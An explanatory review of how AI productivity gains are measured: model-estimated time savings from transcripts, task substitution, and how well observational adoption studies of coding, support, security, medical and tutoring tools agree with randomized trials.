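Survey respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers can ask a language model to make that guess instead. The model reads the transcript of a session in which someone used AI, and estimates how long a competent person would have needed to do the same task without it. The researchers then calculate a time savings factor:

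time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

A factor of 5 means the task took a fifth of the time, a saving of 80%. The method is much cheaper than a trial, can cover millions of tasks, and doesn't rely on the user's memory. But the time the task would have taken without AI is still a guess.

### Three studies

In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Claude estimated both times from each transcript. The researchers then sorted the conversations by type of task, using the US occupational database O*NET, and took the median times for each type. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The estimated saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

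A follow-up by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, covered a million conversations from November 2025. The average task would have taken 3.1 hours without AI and took 15.4 minutes with it, a factor of 12. The follow-up averaged over all conversations, and a few very long tasks can raise an average a lot, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Claude had improved.

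METR used 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the same output without AI. METR instructed it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gave factors from about 1.5 to 13. METR calls these factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became. The bound is soft because someone might gain more from AI on work that these transcripts don't cover.

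Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to finished code. It asked three models how long each of 7,524 changes merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken by hand. Epoch didn't know how long the developers had spent, so it added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors by calendar day. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

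The rise is probably real, though the 2% is only two days out of 101. In the next quarter, which had 422 working days, the share was 0.7%. The level is harder to interpret because Epoch dated the work by when developers saved their changes. Someone who worked on a feature all week and saved it on Friday would appear to have done a week's work in a day, with or without AI.

### How well can a model guess the time without AI?

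Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from JIRA, a program for tracking work, where developers had recorded both an advance estimate and the actual time. On a log scale, which treats mistaking one hour for two the same as mistaking ten for twenty, the correlation with actual times was 0.46 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for the developers'. Claude's estimates therefore accounted for about 21% of the variation and the developers' for about 45% (the squares of the correlations). Claude ranked tasks from shortest to longest almost as well as the developers did (0.44 against 0.50), although it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

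As with the database copies of drug trials, a correlation can't rule out a consistent bias. If Claude doubled all its estimates, the correlation would stay the same, but a factor of 2.5 would become a factor of 5. The estimates from Epoch's three models had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with each other, yet for the typical code change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

Claude also tended to overestimate how long short tasks would take without it and underestimate how long long tasks would take. Suppose someone spends 15 minutes with Claude on a task that would have taken 20 minutes alone. If Claude estimates that it would have taken an hour, the estimated saving is 75%, but the true saving is 25%. For long tasks, the saving is underestimated, but Anthropic found that overestimates were more common overall.

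METR checked its judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight others from the finished work. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale. METR compares this with the 0.46 and 0.67 from Anthropic's test, which were correlations with measured times rather than with people's guesses. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the time without AI by about half. If METR's staff did the same, a judge that matched their estimates exactly would also be too high by about half. The judge's estimates were usually even longer than the staff's.

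The person whose time the model estimates may also differ in skill from the user. METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, so without AI they would probably have finished it sooner than the generic experienced engineer described in the judge's instructions. Chatbot users may be less skilled than the professional whose time Claude estimates. Appel and colleagues report that, by Claude's estimate, users could have done 88% of their tasks without AI. For the other 12%, users would have had to hire someone or go without, so the hours a professional would have needed are not time the user saved.

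Even perfect predictions of how long tasks take without AI wouldn't validate the method as a way to estimate AI's effect, because the researchers could still miss some of the time spent with AI or count tasks the person wouldn't have done without it. A proper test would apply the method to the AI-assisted tasks in a randomized trial, without using the trial's result, and then compare its estimate with the trial's. METR lists this as future work, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

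Anthropic mentions that earlier trials found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss. These results suggest that 80% is too high as a general estimate, but they don't measure the method's bias, because the trials involved different tasks and mostly older models.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

When AI makes some tasks cheap, people do more of them. This is called task substitution, and because of it "how much more productive is she with AI?" has more than one correct answer. METR distinguishes three:

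- Old-task uplift is how many times faster someone could do her pre-AI workload with AI.
- New-task uplift is how many times longer her current workload would take without AI.
- Value uplift is how many times more value she produces in the same working time, given that she can choose different tasks.

In METR's example, a software engineer splits her eight-hour workday equally between writing documents and making code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, but she still spends four hours on each kind of work.

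| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
| Code changes | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

Her old workload took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so old-task uplift is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%. Her new workload takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so new-task uplift is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%. The gain in value depends on how useful the extra code changes are. If value is the square root of documents × code changes, it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

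The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. Suppose a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. With the same formula for value, the engineer still does best by splitting her day evenly, so she goes from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

| | Code changes 2 times as fast | Code changes 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | +33% | +67% |
| Value uplift | +41% | +124% |
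| New-task uplift | +50% | +200% |

Value uplift falls between the other two because the engineer chooses the best mix of tasks she can. In the first example, AI would let her do 1.33 times her old workload in a full day, which would be worth 1.33 times as much. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least that much. Without AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new workload in a day. She did the old workload instead, so it must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, which means value rose by at most 50%.

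Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering for any number of tasks. Their model assumes that working time is fixed, that each task takes a set time which AI never increases, and that people choose the mix of tasks that produces the most value. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything produces twice as much value. People need to know how much AI speeds up each task to choose the best mix, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial did not know this. People may also choose tasks because they enjoy working with AI or want to learn how to use it. METR notes that enough of this behaviour could reverse the ordering.

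Transcripts contain the tasks people do now that they have AI, so a transcript study with a perfect judge would measure new-task uplift, but only on the new tasks for which people used AI. The speedup is usually largest on those tasks.

### Work that is only worth doing because it is cheap

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks people do only because AI has made them quick, much as someone might buy a Cadillac only if it cost the same as a Toyota. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. By the transcript method, he would be doing almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if he would never have given up a day's other work to do those reviews by hand, they must be worth less to him than that work.

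*Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its authors, who began building personal apps once an AI agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the time savings factor is very large. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him compared with the effort.

Tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI may be common. For the validation exercise, one METR staff member reviewed eight pieces of AI-assisted work and judged that 3.5 of them wouldn't have happened without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, respondents said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise.

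The value of a speedup therefore depends on how readily people switch to the tasks that AI has made faster. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If AI makes a task β times as fast, and people spent a share s of their time on it before AI, then:

output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Cunningham used this formula to calculate the gain from a fivefold speedup on a task that takes 10% of working time. The answer depends heavily on whether 10% is the share before or after AI.

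| How people respond to the speedup | Gain if 10% is the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| They need the tasks in fixed proportions (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| They spend the same share of time on the task (ε = 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| They switch readily to the faster task (ε = 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

Transcripts show how people spend their time once they have AI. In the bottom right cell, people spent only about 2% of their time on the task before AI, so there was little existing work to speed up. New-task uplift would be 40% in every row of the right-hand column (0.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4), although the true gain could be less than a quarter of that. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up tasks that people readily switch to, which would make the low figure more realistic.

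Substitution also affects the best-known result from Anthropic's study, that AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. By METR's account, the calculation multiplies the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11% when weighted by wages, by the logarithm of the fivefold speedup, for a total gain of 17 to 18%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the calculation applies a speedup from particular conversations to whole categories of work. The 11% comes from how people worked before AI, which could push the estimate the other way.

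One O*NET category covers translating legal documents, scientific works and news reports. Claude may translate a paragraph in seconds, but a translator still has to check every line of a contract. If people bring Claude the easy paragraphs, or text they would once have left untranslated, the conversations could show a large speedup even though the work translators already did takes about as long as before.

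Data on output raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for the total output of a researcher who spent half her time coding before AI. A standard economic model gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines (95% interval) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 before taking the square root lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is reasonable, partly because Anthropic's output kept rising after AI was already writing most of its code. Others at METR disagree. The estimate also assumes that researchers write only code that is worth their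 time, which Kwa doubts is entirely true.

Another approach is to price the work. Anthropic compared tasks from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the typical task's value rose by about 25% in seven months. A freelance price reflects what the work is worth to someone who would pay for it. A user who would never have hired a freelancer to build his app probably values the app at less than that.

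### What would a trial reveal?

Suppose researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on a set of tasks, timed each one to completion, and also applied the transcript method to the AI-assisted ones. They could easily detect a biased judge by comparing its estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI with the measured times for similar tasks done without it. If the estimates were twice as long as the measured times, a reported speedup factor of 5 would really be 2.5.

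The trial would also measure work that people do outside the chat. Suppose a report would take 90 minutes without AI, but the writer spends 18 minutes with a chatbot and then 27 minutes checking and rewriting the result. The transcript suggests a saving of 80%, but the true saving is 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see this extra work. METR's ten-minute windows can miss time spent reading code elsewhere, though they can also count a full ten minutes for a single short message.

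Appel and colleagues partly corrected for failed attempts by multiplying the time saved on each type of task by the share of attempts that succeeded. Claude's ratings of its own work gave an overall success rate of 67%. The correction lowered the estimated increase in annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points, or to 1.0 when they used data from businesses that run Claude inside their own software. The correction still counts a failed attempt as saving no time, although the user lost the time spent on it.

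Chatbot users choose tasks that they expect AI to do well, much as Facebook's system showed ads to people who were already likely to buy. This isn't a problem when estimating how much AI helps with those tasks, but it is an error to apply the result to a whole job. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes four times as fast with AI for four hours and spends the other four in meetings. She does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, so she is 2.5 times as fast overall.

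A trial that covered all of a participant's tasks would therefore disagree with an accurate transcript study. To avoid mistaking this difference for bias, researchers could ask participants before randomization which tasks they would use AI for, and compare the two methods on only those tasks.

Most trials wouldn't reveal task substitution. In METR's 2025 trial, developers listed their tasks in advance, so AI couldn't change what they worked on. An accurate transcript study of those tasks would match the trial, but both results could still differ greatly from the gain in value. Cunningham points out that the list changes as people get used to AI. Developers who already rely on it may list tasks they would never have attempted by hand, so the trial would no longer measure AI's effect on their old work.

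To measure value uplift, researchers would need a trial that randomized people instead of tasks, let them choose their own work for weeks, and valued everything they produced. Cunningham suggests cheaper tests of substitution, such as asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI. Researchers could also add a delay to each task, such as a minute of CAPTCHAs before people start, and see which tasks they drop.

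METR's 2025 trial timed tasks one by one, so its design could also miss time saved by running several AI agents at once, as some people now do. The staff member with the highest time savings factor in METR's transcripts, about 12, averaged 2.3 main agents at a time, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. METR wants future trials to let people work on several tasks at once, though it isn't sure that the extra tasks are worth as much as the others.

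## Do comparisons of AI adopters with non-adopters match trials?

Nobody appears to have published a true within-study comparison of an AI tool. The next best evidence comes from pairing a trial of a tool with a separate study that compares people who adopted a similar tool with people who didn't. The two estimates can agree by chance, or disagree for reasons besides selection, because the workers, the outcome and the version of the tool usually differ too.

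Most of the adoption studies use difference-in-differences, so their reliability depends largely on what else changed in people's work when they started using AI.

### Parallel trends and busy projects

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters' (the parallel trends assumption). Researchers can't check this for the months after adoption, so they check the months before. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, describe this as a kind of placebo test. They estimate the "effect" of adoption for months before it happened, which should be zero.

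Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer and her colleague each finish 8 tasks a month. In June she starts a project with a lot of code to write, which would raise her output to 12 tasks a month even without AI. She installs a coding assistant on the first day and finishes 13 a month. Her colleague still finishes 8, so difference-in-differences puts AI's effect at 5 tasks a month, when AI added only 1. The study would still pass the test, because the two had the same output until June. When the project ends and her output drops, AI's benefit will also seem to have faded.

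Researchers can look for this problem with a placebo test, which checks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, but the choice of placebo matters. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who adopted AI agents in January 2026. When they moved the adoption date back to 6 October 2025, the estimated effect was −1.1% (95% interval −10.6% to 8.6%), so the adopters probably weren't pulling ahead in the autumn. But none of the engineers had chosen to start anything on 6 October, so the test can't show whether people take up new tools when their work gets busier.

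Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used a better placebo, coding tools without AI. Developers also choose when to install these tools, so if they tend to install them at the start of busy periods, the placebo tools will also appear to raise output.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. In an example from *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), one organisation takes ten times as long as another to resolve a security incident. If the faster one's average rises from 10 to 12, a parallel rise for the slower one could be from 100 to 102 in absolute terms or from 100 to 120 in percentage terms. Bono, Grana and Xu chose percentages because harder attacks should slow everyone down roughly in proportion. This choice can change the estimated effect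 when the groups start at very different levels.

### Copilot's early version

The closest pair concerns the first version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as developers typed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. MIT Sloan reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves. They gave some developers the tool before the rest. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). The results varied between companies. Lobentanzer cites field-experiment estimates of 12.9 to 21.8% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) at Microsoft and 7.5 to 8.7% more at Accenture.

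Demirer and Musolff, who both worked on those experiments, then studied adoption with Yang. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active both over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption. Someone who installs Copilot is at her computer that day, while some potential matches are on holiday. Without the same-day requirement, the estimated effect of Copilot would include that difference.

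The matched developers came from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who looked like non-adopters in the later year may have been using AI privately. However, anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Demirer and colleagues found that this version of Copilot raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 36%. They compared this with the 26% from the experiments to check their method, since both studies covered the same tool in the same period.

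The observational and experimental estimates differ by 10 points. The experiments' standard error alone gives that gap a 95% interval of about −10 to 30 points, so the data can't distinguish perfect agreement from a large bias. The gap would have had to exceed 20 points, which is most of the effect, to be statistically significant. The researchers also knew the experimental result before they began.

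The match also depends on the choice of outcome. The same adopters wrote 228% more lines of code but published only 10% more releases (finished versions of their software). Cui and his co-authors counted completed tasks, for which commits are a reasonable stand-in. If only lines of code had been recorded, the observational estimate would have looked far too high, even with no selection bias.

Other studies of Copilot give smaller figures, partly because they measure the output of whole projects rather than individual developers. He and colleagues cite one that compared Python packages with R packages after Copilot became available, and found 17.8% more new releases for Python. That design avoids the problem of busy projects, because it doesn't depend on when anyone chose to start using Copilot. But the researchers didn't know which packages' developers used it. Another study, which had Copilot's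 own records, found that projects accepted only 6.5% more pull requests. If one developer in a team of five adopts the tool and nothing else changes, a gain of 26% in her work raises the team's total by about 5%.

### The global study in Science

Simone Daniotti and colleagues, writing in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in developers' public commits. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which cover more than 160,000 developers. The gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little evidence that early-career developers benefited. In the three field experiments, by contrast, less experienced developers gained more.

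The sizes differ as well. He and colleagues report that a study of this kind found that a developer who moves to writing 30% of her code with AI makes 2.4% more commits per quarter. The 2.4% is the effect of a certain share of AI-written code, while the 26% is the effect of using a particular tool, so it would be a mistake to call the difference between them bias.

Errors in recognising AI use also shrink an estimate. Suppose AI raises output by 26%, and half of the apparent non-users are using it. Their group's average is then 13% above what it would be without AI, and the comparison gives 1.26 ÷ 1.13, an apparent gain of 11.5%. Such errors could explain a small estimate, but they are less able to explain why the two studies' results differ on who gains, unless the classifier made more mistakes with novices' code. The results may instead differ because employees whose colleagues review their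 work use AI differently from people who publish code on their own.

### Cursor

Hao He and colleagues studied Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's early-2025 trial used. They counted a project as an adopter from the month someone added a Cursor settings file, and identified 806 adopters. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had developed similarly over the previous six months. After adoption, adopters added 28.6% more lines of code (95% interval 4% to 58%), but their commits rose by only 2.6% (−6% to 12%). Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 42%.

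METR found that AI increased the time per task by 19%. Someone working fixed hours would therefore finish 16% fewer tasks, with an interval from 2% to 28% fewer. That interval barely overlaps with the one for commits. Both studies suggest that Cursor, as it was then, brought open-source developers no lasting gain in finished work, but their estimates of the effect differ in size. There was little reason to expect a close match, because METR's developers worked on large, mature projects they knew well, whereas half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer.

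The averages for Cursor don't show how brief the gain was. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and then the gain disappeared. He and colleagues suggest that developers got frustrated and gave up on the tool, and that the more complex code slowed them down later. Both explanations are plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people added a Cursor settings file when they were about to do a burst of work. The test for parallel trends can't rule this out, because it covers the period from six months to two months before adoption. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only months in which a project had at least ten commits, the pattern was weaker but remained.

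### Newer agents at Microsoft

Microsoft's study of two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, found that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The closeness of this figure to the 26% from the field experiments is a coincidence, because Microsoft's engineers had been using other forms of Copilot for years and the 24% is a gain on top of whatever those already provided. There seems to be no trial of these agents in a comparable workplace.

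Murphy-Hill and colleagues had good data by the standards of this field, with 15 months of records from before adoption and a comparison group at the same company that had never used either agent. But the adopters in this analysis all started between 5 and 11 January, and someone who tries a new tool in the first full week of the year may well be starting a new project too. Adoption also spread through teams. When more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none of them had. If one of those teams was about to ship a product, many adopters would have become busier at the same time, and the method would have attributed their extra output to AI.

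Comparing each person's work at different times removes the effect of fixed differences in skill and role. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it, after adjusting for time spent coding and browsing the web.

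Heavy-use weeks could still be unusually productive for other reasons, so Heilman et al. ran seven tests to check. For example, an engineer's use of Copilot hardly predicted her teammates' output (1 to 2%), so team-wide deadlines are unlikely to be the explanation. Using AI in Word or Outlook also had almost no relationship with pull requests.

Another test by Heilman and colleagues is less reassuring than they suggest. They checked whether engineers reviewed less of their colleagues' code in heavy-use weeks, which would mean the engineers had only shifted time from reviewing to writing. Reviews went up instead, which Heilman and colleagues count in favour of a real effect. But Copilot in a code editor should help much less with reviewing than with writing, so if both rise together, the likelier reason is that engineers were getting more done in those weeks anyway.

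The results for light use point the same way. Weeks with 1 to 41 interactions, a count that includes every suggestion Copilot made, had 21% more pull requests than weeks with none. In the same statistical model, an extra hour of coding is associated with 2.2% more pull requests. A few dozen interactions would therefore be worth about nine extra hours of coding, which is hard to believe. Developers probably do a different kind of work in weeks when they don't use Copilot. Copilot may still have an effect, but 40.5% is more likely to be too high than too low.

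### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in customer support. A company introduced an AI assistant in stages to agents who gave technical support to businesses. Across 5,172 agents, the number of issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average and by 30 to 34% for novices, with small effects for the most experienced. The company also ran a randomized pilot, and comparing the pilot's result with the later rollout's would come close to a within-study comparison. The widely quoted 15% can't provide that comparison because it covers the whole sample and doesn't separate the pilot from the rollout.

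*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized comparison at another company, Alibaba. Some of its support agents were randomly given an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The agents could ignore it, so the researchers estimated the effects of both access and use. Chats got shorter and customers' ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

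The studies both found that AI makes support agents faster and that weaker agents gain more, but their results on quality differ. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little average change in customer satisfaction, while Alibaba's ratings improved. The best agents at Alibaba also got worse ratings with AI and had more customers come back, while the best agents in the earlier study mostly gained less. Selection may not explain these differences, since Alibaba's agents handle several short chats about refunds and deliveries at once. Ni and colleagues found that the best agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

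The trial makes the finding about the best agents more believable than an adoption study could. Some agents have top ratings partly through luck, and their ratings will drop in the next period with or without AI. The lowest ratings will rise for the same reason. A before-and-after study would therefore show the gap between agents narrowing even if AI had no effect. Alibaba's control group also included top-rated agents, and their ratings show how large a drop to expect without AI.

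### Security teams

Microsoft has published both a laboratory trial and an observational study of Security Copilot, its assistant for people who investigate possible cyberattacks. In the trial, participants finished their tasks 23% faster with the assistant. For the observational study, Bono, Grana and Xu matched 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 that hadn't. In the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than expected from the comparison group.

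Bono and colleagues rightly call this consistent with trials of AI in other kinds of work, but that means little because their standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0% to 51%, which would include almost any published estimate of AI's effect on speed. Their estimates for the first month (3% slower) and the second (13% faster) were not statistically significant. If AI had no effect and the three monthly tests were independent, there would be a 14% chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level. The study also left out organisations that had used the assistant fewer than 200 times, so it describes organisations that found the assistant worth using. As the researchers point out, an organisation may also buy the assistant because its security team just got a bigger budget, which would pay for more analysts too.

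Later Microsoft trials found much larger effects, but for different tasks. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), 162 freelance administrators worked on access rules in a simulated company. Those with an AI agent were 43% faster at the same level of accuracy. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 analysts sorted suspicious emails, and those with AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. We can't predict from either figure how much AI would change the time a real team takes to close an incident, because much of that time may be spent waiting for someone else.

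Trials can also be biased upwards when participants know which group they are in. People who get a new AI tool may work harder because they're curious about it, and people who don't may lose interest. Almost every trial of AI at work has this problem, since people know when they're using an assistant. In the email trial, however, one group received emails in the order the AI had chosen, with the likely malicious ones first, but didn't know that AI was involved. Bono calculates that the sorting accounted for 83% of the gain and that seeing the AI's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%, so enthusiasm for the tool can explain at most 17%. Researchers can't easily hide a tool whose benefit comes from working with it, such as a coding assistant.

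Adoption studies have this bias too, because adopters also know they are using AI. If enthusiasm raises output for a few months in both a trial and an adoption study, their estimates can agree and both overstate the long-run effect.

### AI scribes in medicine

Medicine has one pair of studies of the same product, DAX, which listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the notes. Lobentanzer describes both. In a trial at UCLA with 238 physicians, DAX changed time per note by −1.7% (95% interval −9.4% to 5.9%). In a study at another health system that compared 99 clinicians with matched colleagues, documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but after-hours time on records rose.

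At first sight the observational study exaggerated the benefit almost ninefold. But physicians in the trial used their AI scribe in only about a third of visits, and some never used it. The same division as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, here by 0.32, turns the effect of access into an effect of use:

| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | −1.7% | −5% |
| 95% interval | −9.4% to 5.9% | −29% to 18% |

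The observational study's 15% estimate falls well inside the second interval. It may be biased, or it may be correct for people who used the tool more. The trial is too imprecise to distinguish between these possibilities, even with about 24,000 visits in each group.

Arithmetic can sometimes show that an estimate is bad without a trial. Lobentanzer also cites a before-and-after study of another scribe, Abridge, in which the average time per note fell by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. By the end of the study, the scribe was producing only 15% of notes. If both figures cover the same notes and the scribe caused the whole drop, each AI-written note must have saved 57 ÷ 0.15 = 380 seconds, or 6.3 minutes, which is more than the 5.1 minutes a note originally took. Either something else helped make the physicians faster, or the two figures describe different groups.

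### Tutoring software

Companies that sell tutoring software can easily show that pupils who use it more make more progress, but those pupils may also be more motivated or have teachers who set aside time for practice. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, even a full year of active participation implied a gain of only 0.14 SD. A usage study that reports a gain several times as large is probably measuring the effect of motivation as well as maths practice.

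The trial provides little evidence about the AI tutor itself, because few pupils used it much. For example, if 10% of pupils used the tutor regularly and it raised their scores by 0.30 SD, the average across all pupils would rise by 0.03 SD, which would be hard to detect in a trial of that kind. The small overall gain therefore neither supports nor contradicts a claim that regular users benefit a lot.

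Researchers who rely on usage data can also measure the wrong outcome. Lobentanzer cites a randomized trial in which university students who studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who studied without it. Logs of the ChatGPT group's study sessions would have shown that they got plenty of help, but not that they did worse on the later test.

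*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty in programming courses. It combined ten studies, four experimental and six non-experimental, and estimated an average effect on exam results of 0.14 SD (interval −0.18 to 0.47). Results depended significantly on whether students could use AI during the exam. Studies that allow it measure how well students perform with AI, while studies that forbid it measure what they have learned. Comparing an observational study of one kind with a trial of the other would produce a gap unrelated to randomization.

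### Which pairs agree?

| Tool | Trial | Adoption study | Same estimand? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Copilot | 26% more tasks (6% to 46%) | 36% more commits | Nearly | Yes, but a bias of 20 points could go unnoticed |
| Cursor, early 2025 | 16% fewer tasks in fixed hours (2% to 28% fewer) | 2.6% more commits (−6% to 12%) | No | Only that there was no lasting gain |
| Support assistants | Shorter chats, higher ratings | 15% more issues resolved per hour | No | On speed and on weaker agents, not on quality |
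| Security Copilot | 23% faster in a laboratory | 30% faster in month three (0% to 51%) | No | The data cannot tell |
| DAX scribe | 1.7% less time per note (9.4% less to 5.9% more) | 15% less time per patient | No: access against use | The data cannot tell |

The early Copilot pair is the only one close to a fair test. Both studies covered the same tool in the same period and estimated the effect of using it on similar outcomes. The adoption study also had a 12-week pretest and reliable records of who used the tool, and it matched people on how active they were on the day of adoption, but it had no local comparison group. This fits evidence from other fields that a good pretest removes most of the bias, but one imprecise pair can't establish that for AI.

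Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem. When Maier and colleagues combined 16 estimates of how coding assistants affect productivity, randomized and non-randomized studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). But only 4 of the 14 studies were non-randomized, and the researchers warn that they had too few to detect a difference. The setting mattered more, with average effects of 0.73 SD in laboratories, 0.19 SD in companies and 0.01 SD in open-source projects. A laboratory trial can therefore be a worse guide to a company's results than an adoption study in a similar company, even if the trial is free of selection bias.

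The data for a proper within-study comparison probably already exist. Alibaba's agents chose when to use the assistant, and the company recorded their choices and their earlier performance. An analyst who had never seen the trial's results could set aside the randomized control group, compare agents who used the assistant a lot with colleagues who had access but rarely used it, and adjust for earlier performance. Ni and colleagues have already estimated the effect of use from the randomization, so the check would take little more than the analyst's time. The companies that ran the Copilot experiments could run the same check.

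## What can be measured once people refuse to work without AI?

To check a survey or an adoption study, researchers need a reliable randomized trial, which requires participants who will work without AI when assigned to. By late 2025, a growing number of software developers were refusing to do this. METR discovered the problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial with newer tools, and its results show how a randomized benchmark can be biased.

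### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a trial that eventually covered 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first one. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that the developers had listed in advance. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
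| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically significant. The change from +19% to −18% is slightly larger than chance would explain if the two results are independent, but six of the original developers are missing from the later figure. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

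The main reason is that developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows what this does to the result. A developer has 200 tasks that would all take equally long by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 100 of them and 60% on the other 100, so it saves 35% overall. If she withholds 40 of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, the trial's average becomes:

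(100 × 10% + 60 × 60%) ÷ 160 ≈ 29%

Randomization still works for the 160 tasks she submitted. Chance decides which of them get AI, so 29% is the right estimate of the saving on those tasks, but not across her whole job. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the data don't include the 40 tasks she didn't submit. If an observational study of all 200 tasks correctly found a saving of 35%, a within-study comparison would count the 6-point gap as bias in the observational study, even though selection in the trial caused it.

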